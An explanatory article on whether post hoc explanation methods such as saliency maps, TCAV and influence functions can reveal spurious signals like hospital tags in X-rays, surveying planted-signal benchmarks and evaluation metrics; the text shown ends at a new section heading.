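# Testing explanation methods on known and unknown spurious signals

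## What are post hoc explanations, and what is a spurious signal?

A post hoc explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves and is computed after training, without changing the model. Engineers use these explanations mostly on neural networks, where a person can't find the reason for an output by reading the millions of internal numbers. Post hoc explanations are often recommended for checking whether a model relies on a spurious signal, also called a shortcut. A spurious signal is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

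*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who works on networks that detect knee arthritis from X-rays. She receives a finished ResNet-50 (a standard image network with 50 layers) that a hospital intends to deploy. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag, a bit of lettering in the image. Can an explanation method help her discover that the model is defective?

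Their experiments used a public collection of knee X-rays, 5,778 for training and 1,656 for testing, with labels from 0 to 4 for the severity of the arthritis. The tag always went with Grade 2, so Grade 2 is the aligned class, meaning the output class that the spurious signal predicts. A model trained on these images can identify Grade 2 without looking at the joint, and it is likely to do so because the lettering hardly varies, while worn joints differ from patient to patient. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

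### Who decides that a signal is spurious

The pixels alone don't show that the tag is meaningless. A radiologist knows that lettering has no bearing on cartilage, and Adebayo and colleagues accept that calling a signal spurious ultimately takes this kind of domain expertise. Some cases require more expertise than the tag does. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, mentions models that used chest drains as a proxy for a collapsed lung. The two are related, since doctors insert drains to treat collapsed lungs. But it takes some knowledge of hospitals to see that a model that depends on the drain is of little use for a patient who hasn't been treated yet.

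Whether a signal is spurious also depends on the task. The 2024 survey uses photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own features, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the background is relevant and the plumage is spurious. The survey calls the correlation between waterbirds and water world-induced, because waterbirds do live near water. It calls a correlation sampling-induced when it comes from how the data were collected, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The correlation with the hospital tag is also sampling-induced.

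*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on predicting how well different algorithms will perform on a problem, has a formal version. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and let $y$ be the label. Then

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment},$$

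where $\perp$ means "is independent of". In the training data the tag carries information about the grade beyond what the joint already gives, and in deployment it carries none. This does not quite match the definition by meaning. If the new hospital happened to tag its Grade 2 patients as well, the tag would go on predicting the grade and would drop out of the formal definition, though a radiologist would object to it as much as before. The formal version does make one difficulty plain: half of it concerns deployment data, which the engineer does not have.

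### Why test accuracy does not reveal it

Practitioners usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training. They normally create this test set by splitting one collection at random, so all the regularities in the training set, including accidental ones, also appear in the test set.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can tell them apart: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and location. All three also work on test images with the same layout, so the test score cannot distinguish between them. The network had learned location, and when the researchers moved the shapes,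 it did no better than random guessing.

If every Grade 2 image in the engineer's test set carries the tag, a model that relies on the tag can get all of them right, while a model that judges the joint will get some borderline cases wrong. She might well prefer the defective model because its accuracy is higher.

Real classifiers show the same pattern. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe one that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. It relied on words such as "Posting", part of the message header, which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Knee X-rays also contain spurious signals. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from these X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid eating refried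 beans.

Testing a model on data from elsewhere can expose a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Finding this shortcut required labelled scans from other hospitals. An engineer who has only the model and the original dataset needs another way to find shortcuts, which explanation methods are supposed to provide.

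### Feature attribution

Feature attribution takes a model, one input and one output class, and scores how much each input feature (each pixel of an X-ray or each word of a text) mattered to the output. The scores drawn over an image form a saliency map.

The simplest score is the input gradient. Let $S_c(x)$ be the number the network computes for class $c$ on image $x$, so that the class with the highest number wins. Then

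$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

which gives, for every pixel, how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the class score. The resulting maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered about for no visible reason. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method averages it over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

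$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies. The maps are more pleasant to look at, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a faithful map may not be smooth.

Gradients have another weakness, for which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example. Take $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although $x$ is the only thing that moved the output from 0 to 1. A tag that makes the network completely sure of Grade 2 could vanish from a gradient map in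 the same way. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, usually an all-black image, to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the model's output for the class. In the example, the path from 0 to 2 has slope 1 for its first half and slope 0 for its second. The average slope is ½, the distance is 2, and $x$ receives the full credit of 1. In general the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The price is the choice of baseline. With a black one, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel, so white lettering can light up and black lettering cannot, whatever use the model makes of it.

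Several other methods recur in the literature:

- Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, computes a gradient but discards the negative values at each ReLU unit on the way back, so the result is sharper and no longer a true gradient.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradient for the class and adds them up into a coarse heat map.
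- LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, greys out patches of the image (or deletes words) at random and fits a small linear model to the outputs that result.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature its average contribution to the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added.

Each of these measures a definite mathematical property of the model. Calling that property "importance" is an interpretation, which Zhou and colleagues argue needs to be justified. A map also shows only a location, so the viewer has to guess what about that location matters. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no selection of patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". *Mask of Truth*, a study that masks parts of medical images, notes a similar problem in photographs of the eye, where a model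 may depend on the correct region but use the wrong feature within it.

### Concept-based explanation: TCAV

Concept-based explanations replace pixels with ideas that a person has a word for, such as "striped" or "hospital tag". The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It takes in the model, a class and a set of example images that the user has chosen to stand for a concept, and it gives back one number for the whole class. For the tag and Grade 2 it would go like this:

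1. The engineer collects X-rays that show a hospital tag, plus a set of random images for contrast. Kim and colleagues got by with as few as 30 images in some experiments.
2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations $f_l(x)$, the internal values at some layer $l$.
3. She trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points towards "tag". This is the concept activation vector.
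4. For each Grade 2 image she computes a directional derivative, $S(x) = \nabla h(f_l(x)) \cdot v$, where $h$ is the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the Grade 2 score. A positive value means that a small push of the activations towards "tag" would raise that score.
5. The TCAV score is the fraction of Grade 2 images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The score reflects the sign of a concept's effect on each image but not its size, so a concept that slightly nudges the prediction for every image gets the same score as one that determines every prediction.

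A saliency map covers one picture at a time, so a score for an entire class is a real convenience. But the user has to think of the concept first. For a related model that estimates age from hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues chose the anatomical regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. That is a sensible list, and a hospital tag is not on it. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of features from a model's activations, do without the user's list, though somebody still has to interpret the entries.)

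### Training-point ranking

The remaining family traces a prediction back to the training data. It takes in the model, its training set and one test input, and it gives back the training examples in order of their influence on that prediction. To measure influence directly, one would delete an example, retrain the model and see what changes, then repeat this for all 5,778 X-rays. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, approximate the answer without any retraining:

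$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

$L$ is the loss (the size of the model's error on an example), $\hat\theta$ is the trained parameters, and $z$ is a training example. The rightmost factor, $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$, describes how the loss on $z$ changes as the parameters change. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by $-H^{-1}$ gives the shift in the parameters due to $z$. The factor on the left converts this shift into a change in the loss on the test input.

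The formula describes the effect of giving $z$ slightly more weight. Deleting $z$ from $n$ examples amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the test loss changes by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. A negative $\mathcal{I}$ therefore means that the training example helped. Some papers use the opposite sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

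The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which is not the case for deep networks. Koh and Liang found the approximation informative anyway. Later work found the estimates inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network and computed influence on the linear model instead. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original network's.

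### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a shortcut

Suppose a colleague tells the engineer that the tags might be a problem. She can compute a saliency map for Grade 2 on a tagged X-ray and see whether it highlights the lettering. She can collect tagged images and run TCAV, or rank the training points for a tagged image and count the tags near the top. She could also paint over the tag and see whether the output changes, which requires no explanation method. Zhou and colleagues use the example of an X-ray timestamp to point out that anyone who knows of an artifact in advance can compare the model's predictions with and without it. People turn to saliency maps because they cannot anticipate every artifact. Explanations are therefore most appealing as a way to discover a signal that nobody suspected. This use is also harder to evaluate, because in an ordinary dataset the evaluators do not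 know the right answer either, which is why researchers plant signals on purpose.

Without the colleague's hint, the engineer has to choose which X-rays to inspect, and the images of four of the five grades contain no tag. She also has to choose which class to explain, and only Grade 2 is aligned with the tag. She can use TCAV to test for tags only if she thinks of them. Even if she happens to open a tagged Grade 2 image and compute the map for Grade 2, she gets the same map that would have settled the question if she had been given the hint. The lettering may be one of several bright patches, and she has to notice it, find it odd, and connect it with other images where the lettering is also bright.

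Some recent methods build this division into their procedure. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches for shortcuts in text classifiers, uses one set of training examples to discover candidate patterns and a separate set to validate them. A saliency map has no such division. A reader who already suspects that the model relies on the tag can use the map to confirm it, but the same map may not lead another reader to suspect the tag in the first place.

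## Why do evaluations plant the signal they look for?

To grade saliency methods on networks trained on ordinary X-rays, a researcher would compute the maps and count how many of the networks' shortcuts they reveal. This requires a list of the shortcuts, and nobody has one. Zhou and colleagues point out that the spurious correlations people hope to find in natural datasets are "by definition, unknown". More generally, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance.

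A radiologist can't supply the missing answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for a label from the features that influence a model's prediction. In the engineer's example, the worn joint is responsible for the label, but the tag influences the defective network's prediction. The correct map therefore highlights the tag's lettering, and a map that highlights the joint is wrong even if it looks better to a doctor.

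### Grading by human judgment

Researchers have often graded explanations by how sensible they look. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguish it from faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

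Measuring whether an explanation helps people do their job doesn't solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users do better, since nonsensical ones would make them distrust the wrong answers. But the highlights wouldn't show which words the model used.

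Instead of asking a human judge, some metrics check whether an explanation's brightest pixel falls inside a box an annotator drew around the relevant object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that such metrics conflate plausibility with faithfulness. This mistake is especially harmful when looking for shortcuts, because a method that always highlighted the knee joint, whatever the network was doing, would score perfectly and never reveal that the network relied on a tag.

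### Grading by deletion

Another family of metrics doesn't involve people. The evaluator deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. A large fall is supposed to mean that the explanation found the features that mattered.

Zhou and colleagues show with a small example how this goes wrong. Their model outputs 1 if either of two features is present, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$, and the input has both. Removing $x_1$ leaves the output at 1, and then removing $x_2$ drops it to 0. Whichever feature is removed first looks useless, although the two are interchangeable. A network that detects a hospital tag in either of two corners would behave this way on an X-ray with a tag in both, and an explanation that correctly ranked one of the tags first would score poorly.

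Two metrics can contradict each other on the same example. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output drops when the highlighted features are deleted, and a larger drop is better. Sufficiency measures how much it drops when only the highlighted features are kept, and a smaller drop is better. An explanation that highlights only $x_1$ gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, because the output stays at 1 without $x_1$. It gets a perfect score for sufficiency, because $x_1$ is enough to produce a 1. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

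Deleting a pixel also means putting something in its place. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on one ResNet-50 and found that their ranking changed with the replacement value. A linear model shows why. If the output is a sum of terms $w_i x_i$, then setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, whereas adding random noise $\xi$ to it changes the output by $w_i \xi$. So for the same model, the best method under zero replacement is to multiply the gradient by the input, as integrated gradients does here, while the best method under added noise is the plain gradient.

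An image full of holes is also unlike anything in the network's training data. Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random from images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the accuracy of a trained network fell from about 77% to 0.5%. But when they trained a new network on images with 90% of the pixels missing, its accuracy reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still there, so the first network must have failed largely because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

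Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the network after each round of deletions, a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). Retraining deals with the strangeness of the altered images, but it tests a different network from the one being explained. If the engineer deleted the tag from every X-ray and retrained, the new network might grade the joint with almost the same accuracy. The engineer would then conclude that the tag had never mattered. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all of a set of redundant features have been removed, and they measure it at several levels of deletion, hoping to see a sudden drop.

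The shape of a map also affects its ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before scoring them. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because it causes ROAR to delete solid patches, which removes more information from the picture than deleting scattered pixels. When Song and colleagues deleted half of each bird photograph without using any explanation, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy if the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a rectangle.

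Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. They attribute the unreliability of many of these metrics largely to the lack of an external reference to check against. Planting a signal is one way to create that reference.

### Label reassignment

Experimenters who paste a tag onto X-rays know where the tag is and which label it predicts, but they can't be sure that the network uses it. A network trained on the tagged images might still rely on the joint, and then a map that didn't highlight the tag would be right. The experimenters need to prove that the network relies on the tag before they can mark any explanation wrong.

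Zhou and colleagues get this proof by spoiling the original labels. With two classes, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern.
2. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise.
3. Add a mark according to the new labels, for instance a watermark on every image that is now labelled positive.
4. Train a network on the result, and measure its accuracy on test images that have gone through the same steps.

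Now consider a classifier that ignores the mark and identifies the true species in a fraction $a$ of the images. It matches the new label if it is right about the bird and the label was kept, or if it is wrong about the bird and the label was flipped. Its expected accuracy is

$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-r) \;\le\; \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

The left side is a weighted average of $r$ and $1-r$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. At $r = 0.8$, even an ornithologist who identified every bird correctly would score 80%. A network with expected accuracy above this limit must be using the mark.

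On a finite test set, a network could beat the limit by luck. Zhou and colleagues bound the chance of this with a binomial tail. They had 100 test images per species, so 200 for a pair. Let $r = 0.5$, which makes the new labels coin flips, and suppose a network gets 95% of the images right. A network that ignored the mark would be guessing, and its chance of getting at least 190 right would be

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200} \binom{200}{n} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{200} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-44}.$$

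Luck is not a serious explanation.

The case $r = 0.5$ also settles what a correct map looks like. Nothing outside the marked region has any bearing on the label, so a network with near-perfect accuracy must be relying almost entirely on that region. Zhou and colleagues add up the absolute scores $|s_i|$ inside the region $F$ and divide by the total over all $D$ pixels:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}.$$

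This should be close to 1, which none of the five saliency methods they tested managed consistently.

With a larger $r$, the answer is less precise. At $r = 0.8$, a network that ignored the mark would still have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 190 of the 200 right, so this result proves that the network relies on the mark. But the birds now help predict the label too, so the network may be using both. If we assign credit by the Shapley value, the averaging rule behind SHAP, the marked region should get a share of at least $1.5 - r$ for a perfect network, which is 0.7 here. Any share from 0.7 to 1 would be acceptable.

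A drawback of the clean case is that its network is unlike the engineer's. A network trained with $r = 0.5$ has learned nothing about terns, because its labels contain no information about them, whereas the engineer's network relies on a tag for one grade and has presumably learned a fair amount about knees as well.

### Why a perfect correlation is not enough

An earlier benchmark shows what can happen without this precaution. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a dataset onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures scored 97% on a test set of skies and bamboo forests without animals. The researchers concluded that it had learned the background, and they graded attribution maps against a mask that assigned all relevance to the background and none to the animal.

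Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset and found that it did well on backgrounds alone, on animals alone, and on the two together. So the 97% shows that a network can classify the background when it sees nothing else, but not that it ignores a dog when there is one in the picture. A map that highlights the dog may therefore be accurate. The mask is also a problem, because cutting out the dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, and its outline is a good clue to what was removed.

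They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), for which Yang and Kim pasted objects into photographs of scenes. Yang and Kim expected an object that correlated with the scene label to receive high attribution, but a network could always classify the scene without using the object.

A subtler problem is that a model can use the absence of a mark. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom edge. A network can recognise the negative images by finding nothing at the top. The correct map for a negative image would then highlight an empty strip, and an evaluator who expected it to highlight the bottom watermark would score it as incorrect. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by scoring the union of all regions where a mark could appear. The engineer's network could use absence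 too, since an X-ray without a tag is never Grade 2 in her data. On such an image, the map would highlight a patch of background with no lettering for her to notice.

### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues took a different approach in their 2022 paper, the one with the knee X-rays. They leave the labels alone and train a network on data in which one class carries the planted signal. They then take images that lack the signal and that the network does not assign to the aligned class, add the signal, and count how often the prediction switches to the aligned class. Writing $x^{+c}$ for image $x$ with signal $c$ added, and $j$ for the aligned class, the spurious score of a model $f$ is

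$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = \Pr\left[\, f(x^{+c}) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j \,\right].$$

If the tag changed the model's prediction to Grade 2 for 900 out of 1,000 such X-rays, the score would be 0.9. A model that scores above 0.85 for one of the planted signals counts as a spurious model. A normal model scores below 0.1 for every planted signal and every class. Models in between belong to neither group. The normal models provide a comparison, because an explanation that highlights the tag for a model that doesn't use it is a false alarm.

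The spurious score is a counterfactual test that compares the model's outputs on the same image with and without the signal. It lets the network learn a real task, so it is closer to the engineer's situation than training on coin flips is. But it is weaker evidence, because a score of 0.9 means only that the tag usually overrides the joint on images of other grades. On a tagged X-ray that really shows Grade 2 arthritis, the joint might still contribute to the prediction, whereas the ideal explanation in this evaluation assigns relevance to the tag alone. The objection to the dogs and birds therefore still partly applies. The word "normal" also refers only to the three signals that Adebayo and colleagues planted, so a normal model may well rely on some other quirk of the X-rays.

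Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found a middle way for text classifiers. They copied some of the texts in a dataset, inserted invented words that did not occur anywhere in the original data, and set the labels of the copies according to those words. The modified dataset was 20% larger than the original. They then made two checks on a test set in which every text contained the planted words:

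- A model trained on the modified data should get nearly everything right. Theirs never scored below 99.7%.
- A model trained on the original data should do no better than chance. Theirs scored 50%.

The second check rules out that something else in the texts predicts the label. In effect, the added texts have $r = 0.5$, because their labels are unrelated to the rest of the text. The other five-sixths of the data keep their proper labels. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by less than one percentage point on average, so the models could still do the real task.

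Miró-Nicolau and colleagues go further and generate the whole dataset. In an artificial picture of a bird, the experimenter can remove the wings without leaving a hole, so the change in the model's output measures only how much the wings mattered. But their formula considers the removal of only one part at a time, so if either the wings or the beak alone would be enough to identify the bird, both get an importance of zero, as in the OR example.

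### What a planted signal gives away

Each of these procedures produces an answer key, and the key contains facts that the engineer doesn't have. An evaluation can easily pass them on to the person who uses the explanation, or to the metric that scores it:

- Which inputs carry the signal. Experimenters can compute maps for tagged images because they know which ones they tagged. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a planted patch in the training photographs led a network to mistake sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch on one of these misclassified sheep, because the patch wasn't in the photograph.
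- Which class the signal is aligned with, and therefore which output to explain.
- Where the signal lies. A metric such as Attr% starts from a mask of the planted region, so it can register a faint glow in one corner that a person would overlook.
- That the signal is visible and has a name. An experimenter can produce any number of tagged images for TCAV.

An evaluation is a known-signal test if the user or the metric is given the identity of the planted signal. In an unknown-signal test, the experimenters know the signal because they planted it, but the user or the method isn't given this information. Experimenters can plant a signal for either test, but a good result on a known-signal test doesn't imply a good result on an unknown-signal test. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers run a known-signal test before analysing a real model, by training a model that is guaranteed to use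 a known feature and checking that their explanation method highlights it.

Planted signals are also usually few, strong and local, for practical reasons. Each new signal requires more training runs. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 spurious and 100 non-spurious models for each signal. A weak signal might not produce a model that passes the reliance check, so they adjusted the intensity of their signals to make the models as spurious as possible. A signal confined to part of the image gives the metric a mask to compare with, which is why the three signals that Adebayo and colleagues used (a tag, a pair of stripes and a blurred background) are all local. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), the signal that separates foxes from cats is a square in the top left or top right corner. Exceptions include the noise that Cardozo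 and colleagues added to every pixel.

Shortcuts that arise by accident may not be so convenient. Most of the newsgroup posts did not contain the header word "Posting", and a hip-fracture detector that Adebayo and colleagues mention relied on the type of scanner, which has no particular location in the image. A method that misses a coloured square in a corner will probably miss shortcuts like these too, but finding the square is only weak evidence that it would find them.

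## How well do explanations show a signal the user already suspects?

If an explanation method fails to show the hospital tags even when a colleague has warned the engineer about them, it will hardly help someone who had no warning. Tests with known signals are therefore the easier case, and even their results are mixed.

### Marks in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues ran an unusually clean test by reassigning labels. They trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar bird species with labels assigned by coin flip. They altered every positive image in one of five ways: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of random pixels, or a watermark. Seventy per cent of the networks scored above 95%, so nearly all the attribution for those networks should have fallen inside the altered region.

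The five methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in the region when the region covered 40% of the image. A map of random noise would have put 40% there, so SHAP's maps were informative, but almost a third of their attribution still went to pixels that had nothing to do with the label. Each method's performance also varied with the manipulation.

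The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for instance, works by hiding parts of an image, so it can easily hide a watermark but cannot add one. If the engineer's network rules out Grade 2 because an X-ray has no tag, a map of that X-ray may well mislead her about the reason.

A method with inaccurate scores could still be useful if the scores rose and fell with the network's reliance on the signal. To test this, Zhou and colleagues followed each network through training, where higher accuracy must mean greater use of the mark. They also trained 120 more networks with progressively less label noise, so that the birds themselves became informative and the networks could rely less on the mark. SHAP's scores followed both changes when the mark was a watermark. For most other combinations of method and manipulation, the trend was weak, noisy or missing.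 If a tag gets 30% of the attribution in one network and 20% in another, that is therefore weak evidence that the first network relies on it more.

They also varied how visible the manipulations were, for instance by changing the watermark's font size. SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, but no other combination of method and manipulation showed a consistent trend. This is a drawback of SHAP, the best method, because people need the most help with marks that are hard to see.

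*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports a more encouraging result for a method that highlights pixels in the training images instead of the test image. The experimenters put a coloured square in the corner of some training photographs of dogs, then used the method to explain the network's output on ships with the same square. As the square became more common in training, a growing share of the most salient pixels fell inside the square. However, a solid square in a fixed corner is among the easiest planted signals to highlight.

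### Words in text

Many text networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives each position in a text a weight and uses the weights to combine the positions into a summary. These weights are part of the model's computation, not a post hoc explanation, but people are tempted to read them as feature attribution because they add up to 1.

Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on these articles. Yet they received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The network's earlier layers had already mixed each word with its neighbours, so it could probably get the information about an article from another position.

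In a second dataset, only the grammatical articles in the first half of each review correlated with the label. Over 11 training runs, these articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. All 11 models were over 97% accurate. Someone who had trained just one of them might have seen attention concentrated on these articles or almost absent from them.

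Attribution methods can do much better than this on text, if the user picks the right one. Bastings and colleagues tested them on short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews and Wikipedia comments, using BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that processes words in sequence). They planted three kinds of shortcut: a single invented word, an invented word that indicates the label only if a second one is also present, and a pair of invented words whose order determines the label. The score is the fraction of planted words found among a method's top-ranked words, using the top one for the first kind of shortcut and the top two for the others. The ranges below cover the three datasets.

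| Method | Model | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Length of the gradient | LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 perturbations | BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
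| LIME, 3,000 perturbations | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The best method for BERT is one of the worst for the LSTM. A method that does well on single words can also do poorly on pairs. In the LSTM, gradient times input finds all the single-word shortcuts but only 35% of the words in word-in-context shortcuts in the long film reviews. A score near 0.5 on a pair typically means that the method found one of the two words, and the other can be ranked much lower. On the Wikipedia comments, a reader of the LSTM's gradient ranking would have to read 26 words on average to find both words of a word-in-context shortcut.

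Precision also depends on how a word's gradient is turned into a single score. The gradient is a vector with one number for each dimension of the word's internal representation. When Bastings and colleagues averaged these numbers, which lets positive and negative values cancel, instead of taking the vector's length, precision on BERT fell from nearly perfect to below 0.5. All these figures come from a single training run per model, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if the models were retrained.

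One of their examples is close to the engineer's situation. A developer suspects that a sentiment classifier has linked particular names with a label, and looks at a sentence containing "eastwood". Gradient length ranks this word highest in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME rank it lowest, and integrated gradients ranks it somewhere in the middle. All four methods explain the same prediction by the same model, so whether the developer's suspicion is confirmed depends on which one she uses.

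### Tags and lines in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran a test much closer to the engineer's problem. They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added an artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images. The artefact was either a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the bottom. This is a known-signal test because their metrics use the signal's exact location, although they describe the signal as unknown.

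The main metric is the fraction of the artefact's pixels that are among the top 10% of pixels in the explanation. It should be zero when the training data contained no artefacts and rise as they became more common. A second metric measures whether the explanation changes when the artefact changes the prediction.

SHAP performed best of the five post hoc methods. It detected the tag very well but the bright lines poorly. The version Sun and colleagues used scores whole patches of the image, and a small tag fits inside a patch while a long thin line does not. Zhou and colleagues also ranked SHAP first, but their version averages gradients pixel by pixel, so the two studies agree less than the shared name suggests.

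Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data had contained the artefact. An edge detector would do the same, because lettering has sharp edges whether or not a network uses it. The engineer would see the tag highlighted and consider her suspicion confirmed, even though the method would also highlight the tag for a network that ignored it.

Sun and colleagues scored only images for which adding the artefact flipped the prediction. This filter makes sense for networks trained with artefacts, since it ensures that the artefact matters on each image. But if they also applied it to the networks trained without artefacts, then even those networks were reacting to the tag on the scored images, and some attribution to the tag would be correct.

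Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP is suitable for finding reliance on spurious signals. Their conclusion is more optimistic than the one Adebayo and colleagues reached on knee X-rays, which was mainly about signals hidden from the user. However, Attri-Net, a network designed to produce its own explanations, performed better overall than any of the post hoc methods tested.

### Concept scores as a shortcut takes over

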